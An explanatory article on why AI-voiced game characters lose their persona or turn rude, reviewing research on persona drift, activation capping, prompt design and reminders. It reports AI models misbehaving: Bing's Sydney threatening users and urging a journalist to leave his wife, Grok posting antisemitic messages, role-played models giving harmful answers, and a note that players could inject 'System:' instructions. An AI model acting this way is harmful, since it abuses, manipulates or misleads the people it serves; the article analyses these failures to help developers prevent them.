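In these experiments, the assistant was the desired persona. The models had no system prompt, and drift meant moving away from that persona. A game character is supposed to move away from it, so the messages in the left-hand column may be the ones that damage Bram's persona. "How do I open this gate?" would draw the model towards the assistant, while a question about the saddest day of Bram's life would probably keep it in character.

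In one of the paper's cases, a user told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information, and the model moved away from its usual assistant persona. A series of practical questions about investing then brought it back, and it refused the next harmful request in half the reruns. That return is a recovery for a chatbot, but it would be persona drift for a game character meant to be a crooked merchant. The case also fits the finding by Luz de Araujo and colleagues that characters fade faster when people give them tasks.

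### Keeping a model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent harmful drift with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum position along the axis. If h is the model's activations at some layer, v is the direction of the axis and τ is the minimum, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

The term h·v is the current position along the axis. Suppose the minimum is 10 and v has length 1. If the position is 12, the method changes nothing. If it is 7, the method adds 3 units toward the assistant to bring it up to 10. The researchers set the minimum at about the assistant's average position and applied it in several layers at once.

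The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 combinations of a harmful role and a harmful question. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used the same tests to choose the best settings, which may make the result look somewhat better than it would on new questions. None of the three models in the study was a frontier model at the time, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

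Capping would suit Bram poorly, because a cap at the assistant's level might prevent cruel remarks by making Bram more like the generic assistant that the developer was trying to avoid. Under the cap, Qwen still accepted the broker's role, but it refused the user's requests or steered the user towards ethical alternatives. A studio with an open model could instead measure Bram's own average position early in a conversation and keep the model near that position, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

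In another experiment, models further from the assistant on the axis were moderately more likely to give harmful answers, but the role mattered too. A model playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than one playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

### Gradual and sudden changes

The characters in *Persistent Personas?* faded over many rounds, but other results suggest that the change can also happen quickly. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. They concluded that a model's position depends more on that message than on its previous position, although each message also reflects the conversation that led to it. If game characters behave the same way, Bram might sound like an assistant when Mei asks about the gate and like a mountain guide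 again when Ana asks about the goats.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly early change in programming assistants in *ContextEcho*. They copied real coding sessions at different points and asked the model in each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They compared the answer with one the model gave after the same amount of meaningless filler, so length alone couldn't explain a difference. With one long session as the context, 17 of 23 models answered noticeably less like a standard assistant than they did after the filler.

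Across 57 sessions, the change in persona was already present at the first checkpoint and did not grow afterwards. On average, replacing the earlier conversation with a summary had almost no effect, so summarising Bram's chat log may save space but is unlikely to restore the character's persona.

The size of the change is less certain. Ding and colleagues had five LLM judges score the answers, and they disagreed even about the direction of the average effect. They agreed more on how the models ranked. In tests from September 2026, GPT-6 showed almost no change, while Claude Opus 5 moved 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Newer models are therefore not all steadier than older ones. Like the work on the Assistant Axis, this study measured how far models moved from the default assistant, so a small change doesn't show that GPT-6 would stay in character for hours in a game.

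Leins and colleagues tested assigned characters with more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, a model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. LLM judges scored the student's symptoms every four turns. The characters still drifted, and reminders of the persona reduced the drift but didn't stop it. This conversation with one friend is closer to Bram's situation than a coding session is, but a party game has more speakers, more interruptions and much more teasing. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists persona drift among the problems of long conversations with game characters, but none of the experiments described here measured it in a live game.

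### When the persona holds

Some personas are very stable, and some apparent drift is a software fault. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and performed automatic checks between conversations. After a series of these checks, it answered its user's greeting as if Paul were somebody else. The long run of repetitive messages seemed the obvious cause.

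That explanation turned out to be wrong. Paul's persona faded because the software sent it only on the first turn and left it out whenever it resumed the conversation. When Fraile Navarro recreated this fault and ran between one and 15 automatic checks, 37 of 40 conversations failed. Putting the persona back restored Paul every time he tried it. With the persona in the system prompt on every turn, he found no failures in 46 tests, including an exact replay of the original conversation.

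The model sometimes stayed in character for a while after losing the system prompt, because the earlier messages could keep the role going. It stayed in character on the next turn in 20 conversations where the user had just had a rich exchange with Paul. In ten conversations where a single automatic check replaced that exchange, the model failed to stay in character every time.

The fault was also easy to miss. In one set of tests, 18 agents without the persona seemed to return to normal after the user corrected them. But when asked who the user was talking to, 17 of the 18 identified themselves mainly as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the persona answered as Paul.

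These conversations involved one model and were much shorter than an evening of play, so they don't show that a persona in the system prompt will last through hours of teasing. But the same fault could easily occur in a game, for example when a player reconnects or when the code removes the system prompt while trimming old messages. If Bram suddenly starts talking like a chatbot, the developer should check whether the game is still sending Bram's persona before rewriting it.

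## What turns a friendly character hostile?

A friendly character can turn hostile because it copies the tone of the conversation, its instructions lead to rudeness, it slips into a hostile role from fiction, or another AI character sets the tone. The evidence is strongest for the effect of instructions. The other explanations have some support, but none of the studies described here tested a friendly game character after an hour of teasing.

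A character that loses its persona and falls back on the model's usual assistant manner becomes blander and more polite, so fading alone doesn't explain why Bram lashed out and told Mei to learn the game.

### Returning rudeness

People tend to answer politeness with politeness and insults with insults. Linguists call this reciprocity and compare it to balancing an account, in which an insult creates a debt and a counter-insult settles it. *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026) tested whether a language model does the same.

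They used five real arguments over parking spaces, which people had filmed and posted on YouTube. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT 4.0 everything the people had said so far and asked for the most plausible response by the next speaker. They then scored ChatGPT's answers and the people's real ones with the same formula:

impoliteness = 2 × (rude formulas) + (rude words) + (1 if the speaker says "you") + (adjusted length).

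A rude formula is a fixed pattern that people recognise as an insult or threat, such as "you" followed by an insulting noun. "You idiot" gets 2 points for the pattern, 1 for "idiot" and 1 for "you", for a total of 4 before the adjustment for length.

ChatGPT's turns scored about half a point lower for rudeness than the people's, largely because it swore less. But it became ruder by about one point every 15 turns. In one dispute, it had a speaker threaten to scratch the other's car with a key. At another point, it replaced a woman's actual words, "Excuse me" and "Could you move please?", with "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone."

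ChatGPT also used implied rudeness, such as sarcasm, more often than the people did, in about 27% of its turns compared with 9% of theirs. When one man threatened another, ChatGPT's suggested reply included "real tough guy, aren't you?" The formula doesn't count implied rudeness, so ChatGPT's lower score doesn't prove that its replies were less hurtful. Tantucci and Culpeper point out that an implied insult can offend more than a direct one.

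The researchers asked ChatGPT what a person in a heated argument would plausibly say next, so it was not speaking as itself or as a friendly character. A good answer is often an insult, and because people usually get ruder as such arguments go on, accurate answers would get ruder too. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show what the researchers conclude, which is that an ongoing argument can gradually override a model's safety training.

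The upward trend can't continue forever, either. Bram's party produces about 1,200 lines an hour. At one point per 15 turns, that would add 80 points an hour on a scale where "you idiot" scores about 4. The experiment doesn't show where the trend would level off.

A model that receives insults directly may react differently. Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2025 experiment by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT 4.0 became less engaged when prompts were rude, but not clearly rude itself. If Bram behaved like that, an hour of insults would make it cold and brief.

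The parking disputes also involved real anger, while Ana, Cole and Mei are teasing each other. If Bram copies their manner, "learn the game" may be an attempt to join in, though a guide can't tease Mei the way a friend can. The line could therefore be a badly judged copy of friendliness rather than returned hostility, and we can't learn from research on real arguments how often that happens.

### Chatbots that stayed calm

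Rude users don't always make a chatbot rude. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with moderators of seven Reddit communities. They invited people whose comments the communities had removed and software had flagged as toxic to talk with a chatbot about how they behaved online. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and were prompted to be kind and empathetic.

Users were hostile in 21% of the chatbots' 553 conversations, for example by swearing, dismissing the chatbot or trying to trick it into breaking its rules. The researchers read 150 of the conversations closely and found that the chatbots "never responded in anger or frustration".

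An occasional outburst is still possible. If 21% of those 150 conversations were hostile, there were about 32 hostile ones. Even if a character had no outbursts in 32 independent conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. In a game with thousands of teasing players, that rate would produce many outbursts.

The conversations were also short, with a median of three messages from each side. Bram's party exchanges six messages in about 18 seconds. Many hostile users got bored and left, whereas Bram's players enjoy the teasing and keep it going. The study is good evidence that a few insults don't automatically provoke a chatbot with a kind prompt, but it provides little evidence about what happens after an hour.

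It is still useful to compare this study with the parking disputes, because both put abusive language in the context of an OpenAI model. The model that had to predict an angry person's next line often produced insults, while the chatbots told to be kind stayed calm. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the instructions caused this difference, but the contrast is some evidence that rude input alone isn't enough to make a model hostile.

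A chatbot's manner can also affect how rude people are to it. In the first half of the study, the chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and 29% of the conversations included hostility. Many users found the chatbots condescending. Foote and colleagues then made the chatbots more casual and had them ask about online behaviour in general, and hostility fell to 11% of conversations. They also changed the invitation, which may have attracted different people, so the new manner may not explain the whole drop.

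This suggests a possible loop for Bram. If it lectures Cole about his language, Cole may insult it more, and each new insult becomes part of the context for its next reply.

### Instructions that invite hostility

A prompt can make a model hostile even when its developer has trained it to avoid abuse. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) simulated online discussions between language models. It found that carefully written instructions alone, without retraining, could make safety-trained models persistently toxic.

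These researchers wanted some toxic behaviour because their simulations were meant to resemble real online arguments. A game developer may also want realism. An instruction such as "react the way a real person would when somebody insults you" could make Bram more believable during a quiet walk but abusive during an hour of teasing.

The study also had models act as facilitators to keep the discussions constructive, but they kept stepping in when nobody needed them. Tsirmpas and colleagues note that unnecessary interventions have caused frustration and toxicity in human communities. Bram's bad timing could contribute to its bad temper in the same way, by provoking more insults for it to copy.

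A public failure in 2025 involved instructions that looked fairly ordinary. On July 8, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI publicly blamed a change to the code and instructions around the model, not the underlying model. It said the change had been active for 16 hours.

xAI said that experiments had traced the behaviour to a few lines in Grok's instructions. These lines told Grok to speak plainly without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to reply like a human and be engaging, and to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. According to the company, the line about tone led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful.

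None of these lines called for hate speech, but the trouble came when the thread already contained some. xAI was explaining its own failure and gave no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed or whether something else did too.

The case matters for Bram because "match the players' energy" is natural to write in a game character's prompt. The instruction makes Bram cheerful while the players are cheerful. Once they start trading insults, Bram can follow it only by joining in, even though another line in the prompt tells it to be warm. A developer who tests Bram with ten minutes of polite conversation would never notice the conflict.

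Persona traits can have the same effect. Suppose the prompt describes Bram as a blunt old guide who hates wasting time. Mei's missed turn gives the model an occasion to express both traits, which it does with "learn the game." The developer may have imagined Bram as gruff but kind-hearted. However, if the prompt describes his gruffness in three sentences and his kindness in one word, the model has much more material for being gruff.

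### Playing a part from a story

A model is also trained on many stories, and a conversation may come to resemble one of them. If a player mocks a character, challenges it and calls it a traitor, the most familiar continuation may be a villain's speech. On this account, Bram could turn hostile without a rude instruction or any anger of its own, because a guide turning on his party would be a plausible next step in the scene.

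The early chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, code-named Sydney, is the best-known example. Microsoft released it in February 2023. When a user corrected it about the year, it told him that he had not been a good user. It also told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened people in other conversations.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* explains such threats as a performance. The training text contains many characters, human and artificial, who fight to survive, so a chatbot can play that part without any wish to survive. This would explain why the chatbot's outbursts sounded like science fiction.

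But sounding like science fiction doesn't prove that the model was continuing a story. Microsoft's explanation at the time was that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes tried to reflect the user's tone. The company soon limited conversations to five turns. A long chat, a copied tone or a familiar role could each lead to the same transcript, and a published screenshot isn't enough to tell them apart.

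The story account is also hard to test because it fits almost any outcome. It can explain cruelty as Bram playing a villain and kindness under pressure as Bram playing a loyal friend. To be useful, the account has to predict which scenes will produce which behaviour. For example, it might predict that Bram will become more hostile when players call it a traitor than when they use equally rude words that fit no plot.

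### Guards and prisoners

The Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971 comes closer to testing how a role affects behaviour. College students played guards and prisoners in a mock prison, and the researchers stopped the experiment after guards abused the prisoners. Psychologists have criticised the study heavily. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) borrowed its setting for conversations between two copies of a language model.

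One copy played a guard who aimed to keep order. The other played a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers made the guard abusive, respectful or neither, and the prisoner rebellious, peaceful or neither. The guard spoke ten times and the prisoner nine. A separate program then estimated whether each message was toxic.

They tested five open models. Two failed in most conversations, for example by swapping roles, so the analysis covers 993 conversations by the other three, Llama 3, Command-r and Orca 2. The table shows how each personality changed the share of toxic messages in a conversation, compared with leaving that character's personality blank.

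| Assigned personality | Change in the share of toxic messages |
|---|---|
| Abusive guard | +25.3 percentage points |
| Respectful guard | −12.4 points |
| Rebellious prisoner | +10.2 points |
| Peaceful prisoner | +2.6 points |

The guard's personality mattered most. This is strong evidence that prompts influence behavior, because the researchers changed only the personality description. The result for the respectful guard is more informative than the result for the abusive one, since a model told to be abusive can be expected to be abusive. When a respectful guard faced a rebellious prisoner, toxicity stayed low on both sides. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Bram's situation, and the polite persona held, though only for ten messages.

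Toxic messages also appeared when neither character had an assigned personality. Campedelli and colleagues take this as a sign that the roles alone can produce hostility. However, the guard and prisoner also had conflicting goals, and the experiment didn't test a conflict between other roles, such as two merchants arguing over a price, so the hostility may have come from the conflict as much as from the roles.

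Some prompts said the conversation was part of a study inspired by the Stanford experiment, but this made little difference. If the models were replaying a famous story, one might expect naming it to make them act it out more fully. But a prison with a guard in it may already have been enough of a cue.

The study found little evidence that characters become ruder by matching each other's rudeness. Toxicity usually stayed level or peaked early and then fell, and it rose in only a minority of conversations. The researchers also tested whether the toxicity of one character's message helped predict the toxicity of the other's next message, and found no consistent pattern. But each character sent at most ten messages, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Guards were also more toxic on average when the prisoner was rebellious, so they did respond to the prisoner in some way.

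The experiment used small or mid-sized models from 2023 and 2024, and no humans took part. A current model may become hostile less easily or play a cruel character more convincingly. The experiment is most useful for its method, which was to change each character's description separately and measure the result.

### When another character sets the tone

The prison conversations also show that one AI character's personality can affect another's behaviour. The guard's assigned personality changed how toxic the prisoner was, even though the prisoner never received the description of the guard and could respond only to what the guard said.

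Ko and Geiping found a similar effect in debates, where models drifted towards their partners' style. Neither study put a friendly character in a group with a hostile one and a few humans, so the size of the effect in a game is unknown.

Suppose the writers add a captured bandit to Bram's party and want him to be foul-mouthed. Every insult the bandit directs at the players also goes into Bram's context. Bram's developer might find that Bram is friendly in every test without the bandit but rude after 20 minutes with him, even though nobody changed Bram's prompt.

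A hostile AI character can also keep going longer than a human. Many of the hostile users in the Reddit study gave up when the chatbot wouldn't react, but a bandit prompted to insult people will continue for as long as the game calls the model. If Bram answers him, the two can fill the chat with insults that the players did not start. Limiting how long characters reply to each other, as Guo and colleagues do with their decay rule, would give Bram less abuse to copy but would not change the tone of the remaining lines.

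### Rivalry that the designer wants

Some games need rude characters. A character who congratulates the player after every defeat would make a poor rival, and players of competitive games often expect opponents to taunt them.

Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, has explored generating such taunts automatically. Lenta.ru's *Activision запатентовала ИИ для реплик NPC* (2026) reports that the company's patent application, "Methods and Systems for Applying Machine Learning to Generate Gameplay Audio", appeared on November 12, 2026. The application describes a system that analyses players' spoken reactions and trains computer-controlled allies and enemies to imitate how those players talk, including their taunts.

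An Activision filing with the same title was already public in 2024. Its basic method, as quoted by eXputer, pairs each recorded reaction with the game event that caused it. A neural network then learns to generate reactions for characters when something similar happens. If players tend to gloat after a difficult shot, an enemy could learn to gloat after making one.

*Activision Patent Trains NPC Trash Talk on Player Voice Chat* (Mercer, 2026) reports that Activision's patent application lists Discord and TeamSpeak as possible sources of voice-chat recordings. Activision has not confirmed that it will use the system in any game, and companies often patent ideas they never build.

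Recordings of competitive players are likely to contain slurs and harassment as well as taunts. Z0RN (2026), in *Activision Blizzard*, reports that filters are supposed to remove insults and other problematic language. Separating abuse from rivalry will be difficult, because the recordings leave out much of what makes a taunt acceptable. Two friends can call each other useless all evening and enjoy it. A network trained on their insults, with no information about their friendship, may direct the same words at a stranger who has just lost five matches in a row.

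The application covers allies as well as enemies, which makes the distinction more important. If an enemy sniper who has just shot Mei tells her to "learn the game", that is ordinary rivalry. She is trying to beat him, she can take revenge, and the writers gave him that attitude. Bram is supposed to help her, but he says the same thing when she needs directions. It also matters whether the player has agreed to this kind of play.

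A character that had learned taunts in training could be rude in its first line, before anyone had insulted it. Bram was friendly at first, so the developer has more reason to check its instructions and what the players said during the hour than its training.

### Which explanation fits Bram?

Controlled experiments show that changing a character's description can make the character more or less toxic, so Bram's prompt is the first thing to check. It includes instructions to be warm and encouraging, but it may also describe Bram as blunt or include instructions to match the players' tone or react like a real person. If so, the outburst may have resulted from Bram following the prompt as a whole.

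If the prompt contains nothing of the kind, copied banter is the most plausible cause. Bram's remark came after an hour of similar remarks from the players, and models pick up the manner of the people or programs they talk to. But this explanation is inferred from related research. In the experiments closest to Bram's case, chatbots with kind or respectful instructions stayed polite when others were rude, though those conversations were far shorter than an evening of play.

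The story explanation is weaker for this remark. "Learn the game" sounds like something a player would say, and nothing in the scene casts Bram as a villain. The explanation would be more likely if Bram had started talking about betrayal or revenge.

Another AI character can't be responsible, because Bram was the only one in the party. If the merchant or the bandit had been there, the developer would also have to consider what they said, including any lines the players found funny and didn't report.

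## What can a better prompt fix?

A better prompt can fix failures caused by missing guidance. For example, it can give a character the option to stay silent or instructions for handling insults. It helps less when the model already has the right instruction but doesn't follow it.

Suppose Bram's entire system prompt is "You are Bram, a friendly and witty guide." A friendly guide might well thank Ana for what looks like a compliment. After an hour of jokes about Cole's jumping, a witty one might joke about Mei's sense of direction. The prompt doesn't mention that three people share the chat, that most of their remarks are meant for each other, or that Bram is allowed to stay silent.

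### A longer prompt, line by line

The table shows how to build a better prompt one line at a time. "Design reasoning" means that a line seems sensible but none of the studies described here tested it.

| Line in Bram's prompt | Failure it targets | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Bram, an old mountain guide. You are patient with beginners and want all three players to reach the summit." | Hostile tone | Evidence: changing a character's description changed how toxic it was |
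| "Each chat line starts with the speaker's name. Recent events appear under EVENTS, with who saw them." | Taking sarcasm literally, answering for somebody else | Evidence from related tasks |
| "If the latest line needs no answer from you, write only PASS." | Speaking out of turn | Mixed evidence: models with this choice still spoke too often |
| "If a remark could be praise or mockery, do not thank, scold or explain the joke. Help with what is happening, or write PASS." | Thanking a player for mockery, taking offence at praise | Design reasoning |
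| "If a player insults you, stay calm and answer any question in the remark." | Returning insults | Some evidence, from short conversations |
| "Joke about yourself and your goats, not about a player's skill. When a player has just failed or needs help, help without joking." | Hurtful teasing | Design reasoning |
| "Use one or two short sentences, with directions first." | Long replies in a fast game | Mixed evidence |
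| Four example exchanges | All of the above | Mostly design reasoning |

The line about names and events helps only if the game's code supplies them. For example, the code can give the model a note that Cole fell into a trap four seconds ago and that Ana and Mei saw it, followed by the remark "Great jump, genius". This is the best-supported change to what the model receives. Fukuda and colleagues found that a model was much worse at identifying who a remark was meant for when it lacked the earlier conversation. The game coach that Luo and colleagues describe became far more accurate when its developers used structured game records.

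The game must also recognise PASS and display nothing. Bhagtani and colleagues gave their models a similar choice, and most still spoke too much, so this line lets the model stay silent but won't reliably make it do so. A separate scheduler can decide whether Bram speaks, instead of the model that writes his lines.

The line about ambiguous remarks is useful because Bram doesn't have to detect sarcasm correctly. Suppose Mei says "Great directions, Bram." Let p be the probability that she is mocking Bram, a the harm of thanking a player who was mocking, and b the harm of a cool reply to a player who was sincere. A neutral reply is better when pa > (1 − p)b, or

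p > b / (a + b).

If a mistaken thank-you is twice as bad as a cool reply, Bram should stay neutral whenever mockery is more than one-third likely. If the studio thinks a mistaken thank-you is funny and only half as bad, the threshold rises to two-thirds. The model can't measure the likelihood of mockery precisely, but the formula helps a designer decide how widely to apply the rule. Ana's remark to Cole is an easier case, because Bram loses almost nothing by staying out of it.

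The line about insults also tells Bram to answer any question. If Cole shouts "Which lever, you useless goat?" during a fight, he still needs to know which lever, and Bram would fail as a guide by only asking him to be polite.

The four example exchanges could look like this.

| What happens | What Bram writes |
|---|---|
| Cole falls, and Ana tells him "Great jump, genius" | PASS |
| Cole asks "Which lever, you useless goat?" | "Left one. My goats found it first." |
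| Mei says "I missed the turn again" | "Back to the red gate, then right." |
| Mei says "Thanks, Bram, that worked" | "Glad it did. Mind the loose stones." |

The last example shows Bram responding warmly to sincere thanks, because a set containing only insults and mistakes could teach Bram to expect trouble. Bram may also repeat details that the examples share. If every example mentions goats, Bram may mention goats in every reply.

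Research on including examples in prompts is mostly about labelling sarcasm. The examples helped in some tests and made no difference in others. This research doesn't show whether examples would improve a game character's timing or manners.

### The same scene under both prompts

The table below is an illustration of what each prompt might produce, not a test result. No model wrote these replies.

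| Moment | With the one-line prompt | With the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tells Cole "Great jump, genius" | "Thank you, Ana!" | PASS, so the players see nothing |
| Cole, still in the pit, calls Bram a useless goat | "Says the man in the hole!" | "My goats take offence. Ladder's on your left." |
| Mei misses a turn after an hour of teasing | "Learn the game, Mei." | "Back to the red gate, then right." |
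| Mei says "Great directions, Bram" and means it | "Happy to help, Mei!" | "The bridge is next. Stay close." |

In the last row, the longer prompt makes Bram less pleasant to play with. Mei's praise was sincere, but Bram ignored it because the words could have been sarcastic. A studio could make this happen less often by telling Bram to accept praise when it fits recent events, for example when Mei has just reached the right gate.

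Neither prompt would make Bram offer Cole the ladder if everyone stayed quiet. The developer would also need code that calls the model after a fall or a period of silence.

### Reminding the model of its persona

The longer prompt can still lose influence over an hour of chat. Leins and colleagues tested whether a developer can counter persona drift by adding instructions during the conversation. In their simulated chats about the school day, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with ADHD. A copy of DeepSeek played a friend who listened attentively and asked short questions.

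The researchers wrote one persona with strong symptoms and one with moderate symptoms. The two prompts differed only in words such as "often" and "sometimes". For each combination of model, persona and method of reminding, they ran 25 conversations of 28 turns, 14 from each speaker.

After every four turns, all four models judged those turns without seeing earlier ones or the persona prompt. Each judge rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, using a questionnaire that psychologists designed for observers of adults with ADHD. The total score, from 0 to 54, was the sum of the judges' average ratings for each symptom. A falling score meant the student was showing fewer of the assigned symptoms.

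They tried three kinds of inserted text:

- A short reminder told the model to remember the persona in the system prompt and reflect it naturally.
- A full repetition gave the model the entire persona prompt again.
- A specific instruction told the model what to change. A separate monitoring model received the persona, the latest four messages and a table showing how each symptom's rating had changed since the start. It then wrote two to four sentences of advice suited to that point in the conversation.

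The researchers inserted the short reminder and the full repetition either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or only when the student had drifted. They inserted the specific instructions only when the student had drifted. The program checked for drift after every fourth turn from turn 8 to turn 24, and counted the student as having drifted if the total score had moved at least about 4.3 points, in either direction, from the conversation's first score. Each inserted text stayed in the context only for the student's next reply.

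| Inserted text | When | First score | Final score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 27.5 | 7.6 | None |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

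Without any inserted text, the student lost most of the assigned symptoms in 28 turns. All five methods slowed the loss, but none stopped it. The specific instructions worked best by a wide margin, but even with them the score fell by almost eight points. About six of those points were lost between the first and second scores, before the program had inserted anything, so the 87% figure applies only to what happened afterwards.

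Waiting for the character to drift before reminding it had no clear overall advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. The typical conversation that waited for drift used four full repetitions or five short reminders, while the fixed schedule always used three. Leins and colleagues suggest that waiting is a handicap because the program can't react until the character has drifted.

Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better overall than the short reminder. The difference was not statistically significant for either persona on its own, so Leins and colleagues treat it as tentative. The short reminder clearly slowed drift in the student with strong symptoms but not in the one with moderate symptoms, perhaps because a vague reminder is too weak to bring back a subtle trait.

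The specific instructions may have helped less than their result suggests, because the monitoring model saw ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success. Its advice could have helped the student do well on the questionnaire without making the portrayal better. The judges agreed closely with one another, but they were the same four models that played the student, and no person checked their ratings.

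The experiment also can't show whether the specific instructions helped because they came from an extra model, used the latest conversation or named particular behaviours. A steady score doesn't mean a good performance, either. The target was the student's behaviour in the first four turns, so a poor portrayal at the start would have become the standard for the rest.

### What this means for repeating Bram's instructions

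A developer who repeats Bram's instructions should begin early, because the student lost several points within the first eight turns. The reminders also seem to wear off quickly. On the fixed schedules, the score dropped by about five points on average over each stretch without an inserted text and hardly changed over each stretch with one. Part of that difference comes from the steep early drop before the first reminder.

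Bram's game could add a reminder to the context for every reply. A 40-word reminder would be 0.4% of a 10,000-word context. However, Leins and colleagues never tested this. When they used five reminders on a fixed schedule instead of three, in a separate set of conversations, the overall decline was only slightly smaller.

The reminder's content probably matters more. A generic reminder would tell Bram that it is a patient guide, while a specific one might read, "Your last two replies mocked Cole. Mei has just missed a turn, so give her the direction without a joke." A model could check Bram's recent lines in the background and write the specific reminder, which would add cost but needn't delay the next reply. The developer should give that model approved Bram lines to compare against, because Bram's first few replies could already be wrong.

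Repeating the whole system prompt can backfire if the prompt contains the cause of the hostility. For example, if it includes an instruction for Bram to match the players' energy, every repetition makes that instruction prominent again. The developer should fix such lines before repeating the prompt.

The experiment inserted its reminders as user messages that began with "System:". That was safe with one simulated friend, who never saw them. In a party game, Cole could type the same prefix and add his own instruction. Bram's game should put reminders in a part of the context that players can't write to.

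These suggestions also rely on results from conversations with one patient friend. Those results may not hold in a noisy group, where Bram may drift from its persona faster than it did when answering the friend's polite questions.

### Changing the prompt as the game changes

Epic Games' tool for building characters in Fortnite, called conversations, lets a creator change a character's instructions during play. The creator first fills in two fields. According to Epic Games, Personality defines the character's emotional manner, and Knowledge defines what it knows at the start of a session. Bram's Personality field would describe his patience and the goats, and his Knowledge field would contain the players' names and the route.

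The creator can then use Verse, Fortnite's programming language, to add or remove prompts while people play. In an example from Epic Games, a cosmic being wants players to press a button. If a player tries to leave the room without pressing it, the game can send the character a prompt about that. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes using the same method to update a character on a player's statistics or the state of the world.

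With this method, the developer can move some of Bram's rules out of the standing prompt. Instead of keeping a permanent rule against joking when a player has just failed, the game could add "Mei has just missed a turn. Give her the next direction" when that happens, and remove it once she is back on the path. This resembles the specific instructions in the persona experiment, except that ordinary code triggers them. The game can detect that Mei missed the turn but not whether she is upset or laughing, so the added line should suit both.

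Old prompts can cause new mistakes if the code doesn't remove them. If the note about Cole's fall stays in the context for ten minutes, Bram may take Ana's sincere praise for a later jump as mockery.

Epic's Prompt Editor Tool lets a creator test a character without starting a game, either through a text conversation or with a bulk-response option. Clicking on a reply shows which prompt triggered it and which earlier messages influenced it. In one of Epic's examples, a restaurant cashier talks about perfecting their craft in the kitchen. Epic suggests adding a line saying that the cashier works only at the register, and another saying who works in the kitchen.

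That repair would suit Bram's simpler mistakes, such as claiming to have built a bridge that another character built. The window is less useful for finding the failures in Bram's scene, because a creator typing alone has to imitate three friends talking over each other.

Epic launched the tool in April 2026 for experiments only. In July, Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) set a date for publishing games with these characters, and Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* confirms that creators can now do so. Epic also supplies ready-made personas and voices for 36 Fortnite characters. Creators can edit most of them, but Epic has locked 17, including Peely, so creators can't rewrite those characters' personalities.

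The tool also clears the model's session after each round. This limits how long a character can drift, but Bram would forget the party's jokes along with the insults unless the game saved some of the conversation and restored it.

### When the instruction is already there

Players can still complain about a problem that the prompt explicitly addresses. In *LeagueBot*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2026) built a voice companion for beginners at League of Legends, a fast competitive team game. It ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and could look up the score, the player's equipment and other game data. Thirty-three beginners each played one match with it and one without.

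The prompt contained three instructions to reply in one or two sentences, each marked "IMPORTANT", and an instruction to put advice before the reason. Yet some players complained that long explanations delayed the answer they needed. One said that friends, unlike the companion, give shorter answers and start with the conclusion.

Lee and colleagues report no measurements of reply length, so we can't tell how often the model broke the limit. Two full sentences may be too long in the middle of a fight. The prompt also contained conflicting instructions. The model was supposed to avoid explanations but also explain its advice briefly, and it was not supposed to act like a coach, though the prompt suggested asking players what they could do differently next time. More emphasis on brevity would not resolve those conflicts.

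The researchers had already changed several things after a pilot test with six players, and only some of the changes were to the prompt.

| Problem in the pilot | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| The companion started talking during fights | They switched off the feature that let it speak after a silence |
| Its advice was vague, such as "Both are fine" | They rewrote the prompt to ask for a clear recommendation first |
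| It repeated the same comforting phrases | They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more varied |
| It offered no help before the match | They gave it information about the players' choices of characters |

Switching off a feature prevents unwanted speech more reliably than asking the model to be quiet, but it would also stop Bram from warning anyone about the rotten bridge.

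LeagueBot is also a useful but incomplete test of teasing. Its prompt described a close friend who teases and nags a little, and included "Died again... seriously, focus up" as a line to imitate, which is similar to "learn the game". Even so, 16 of the 33 players mentioned its encouragement in interviews, and on average the players felt less tense with it than without. One said it had comforted them after a mistake.

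So a teasing persona doesn't have to seem hostile. The same prompt also included instructions to comfort players and stay on their side, which may have kept the teasing gentle. But the model had much less banter to copy than Bram does. The matches averaged about 26 minutes, the companion spoke to one player, and the researchers had turned off the game's text chat because it often contains abuse.

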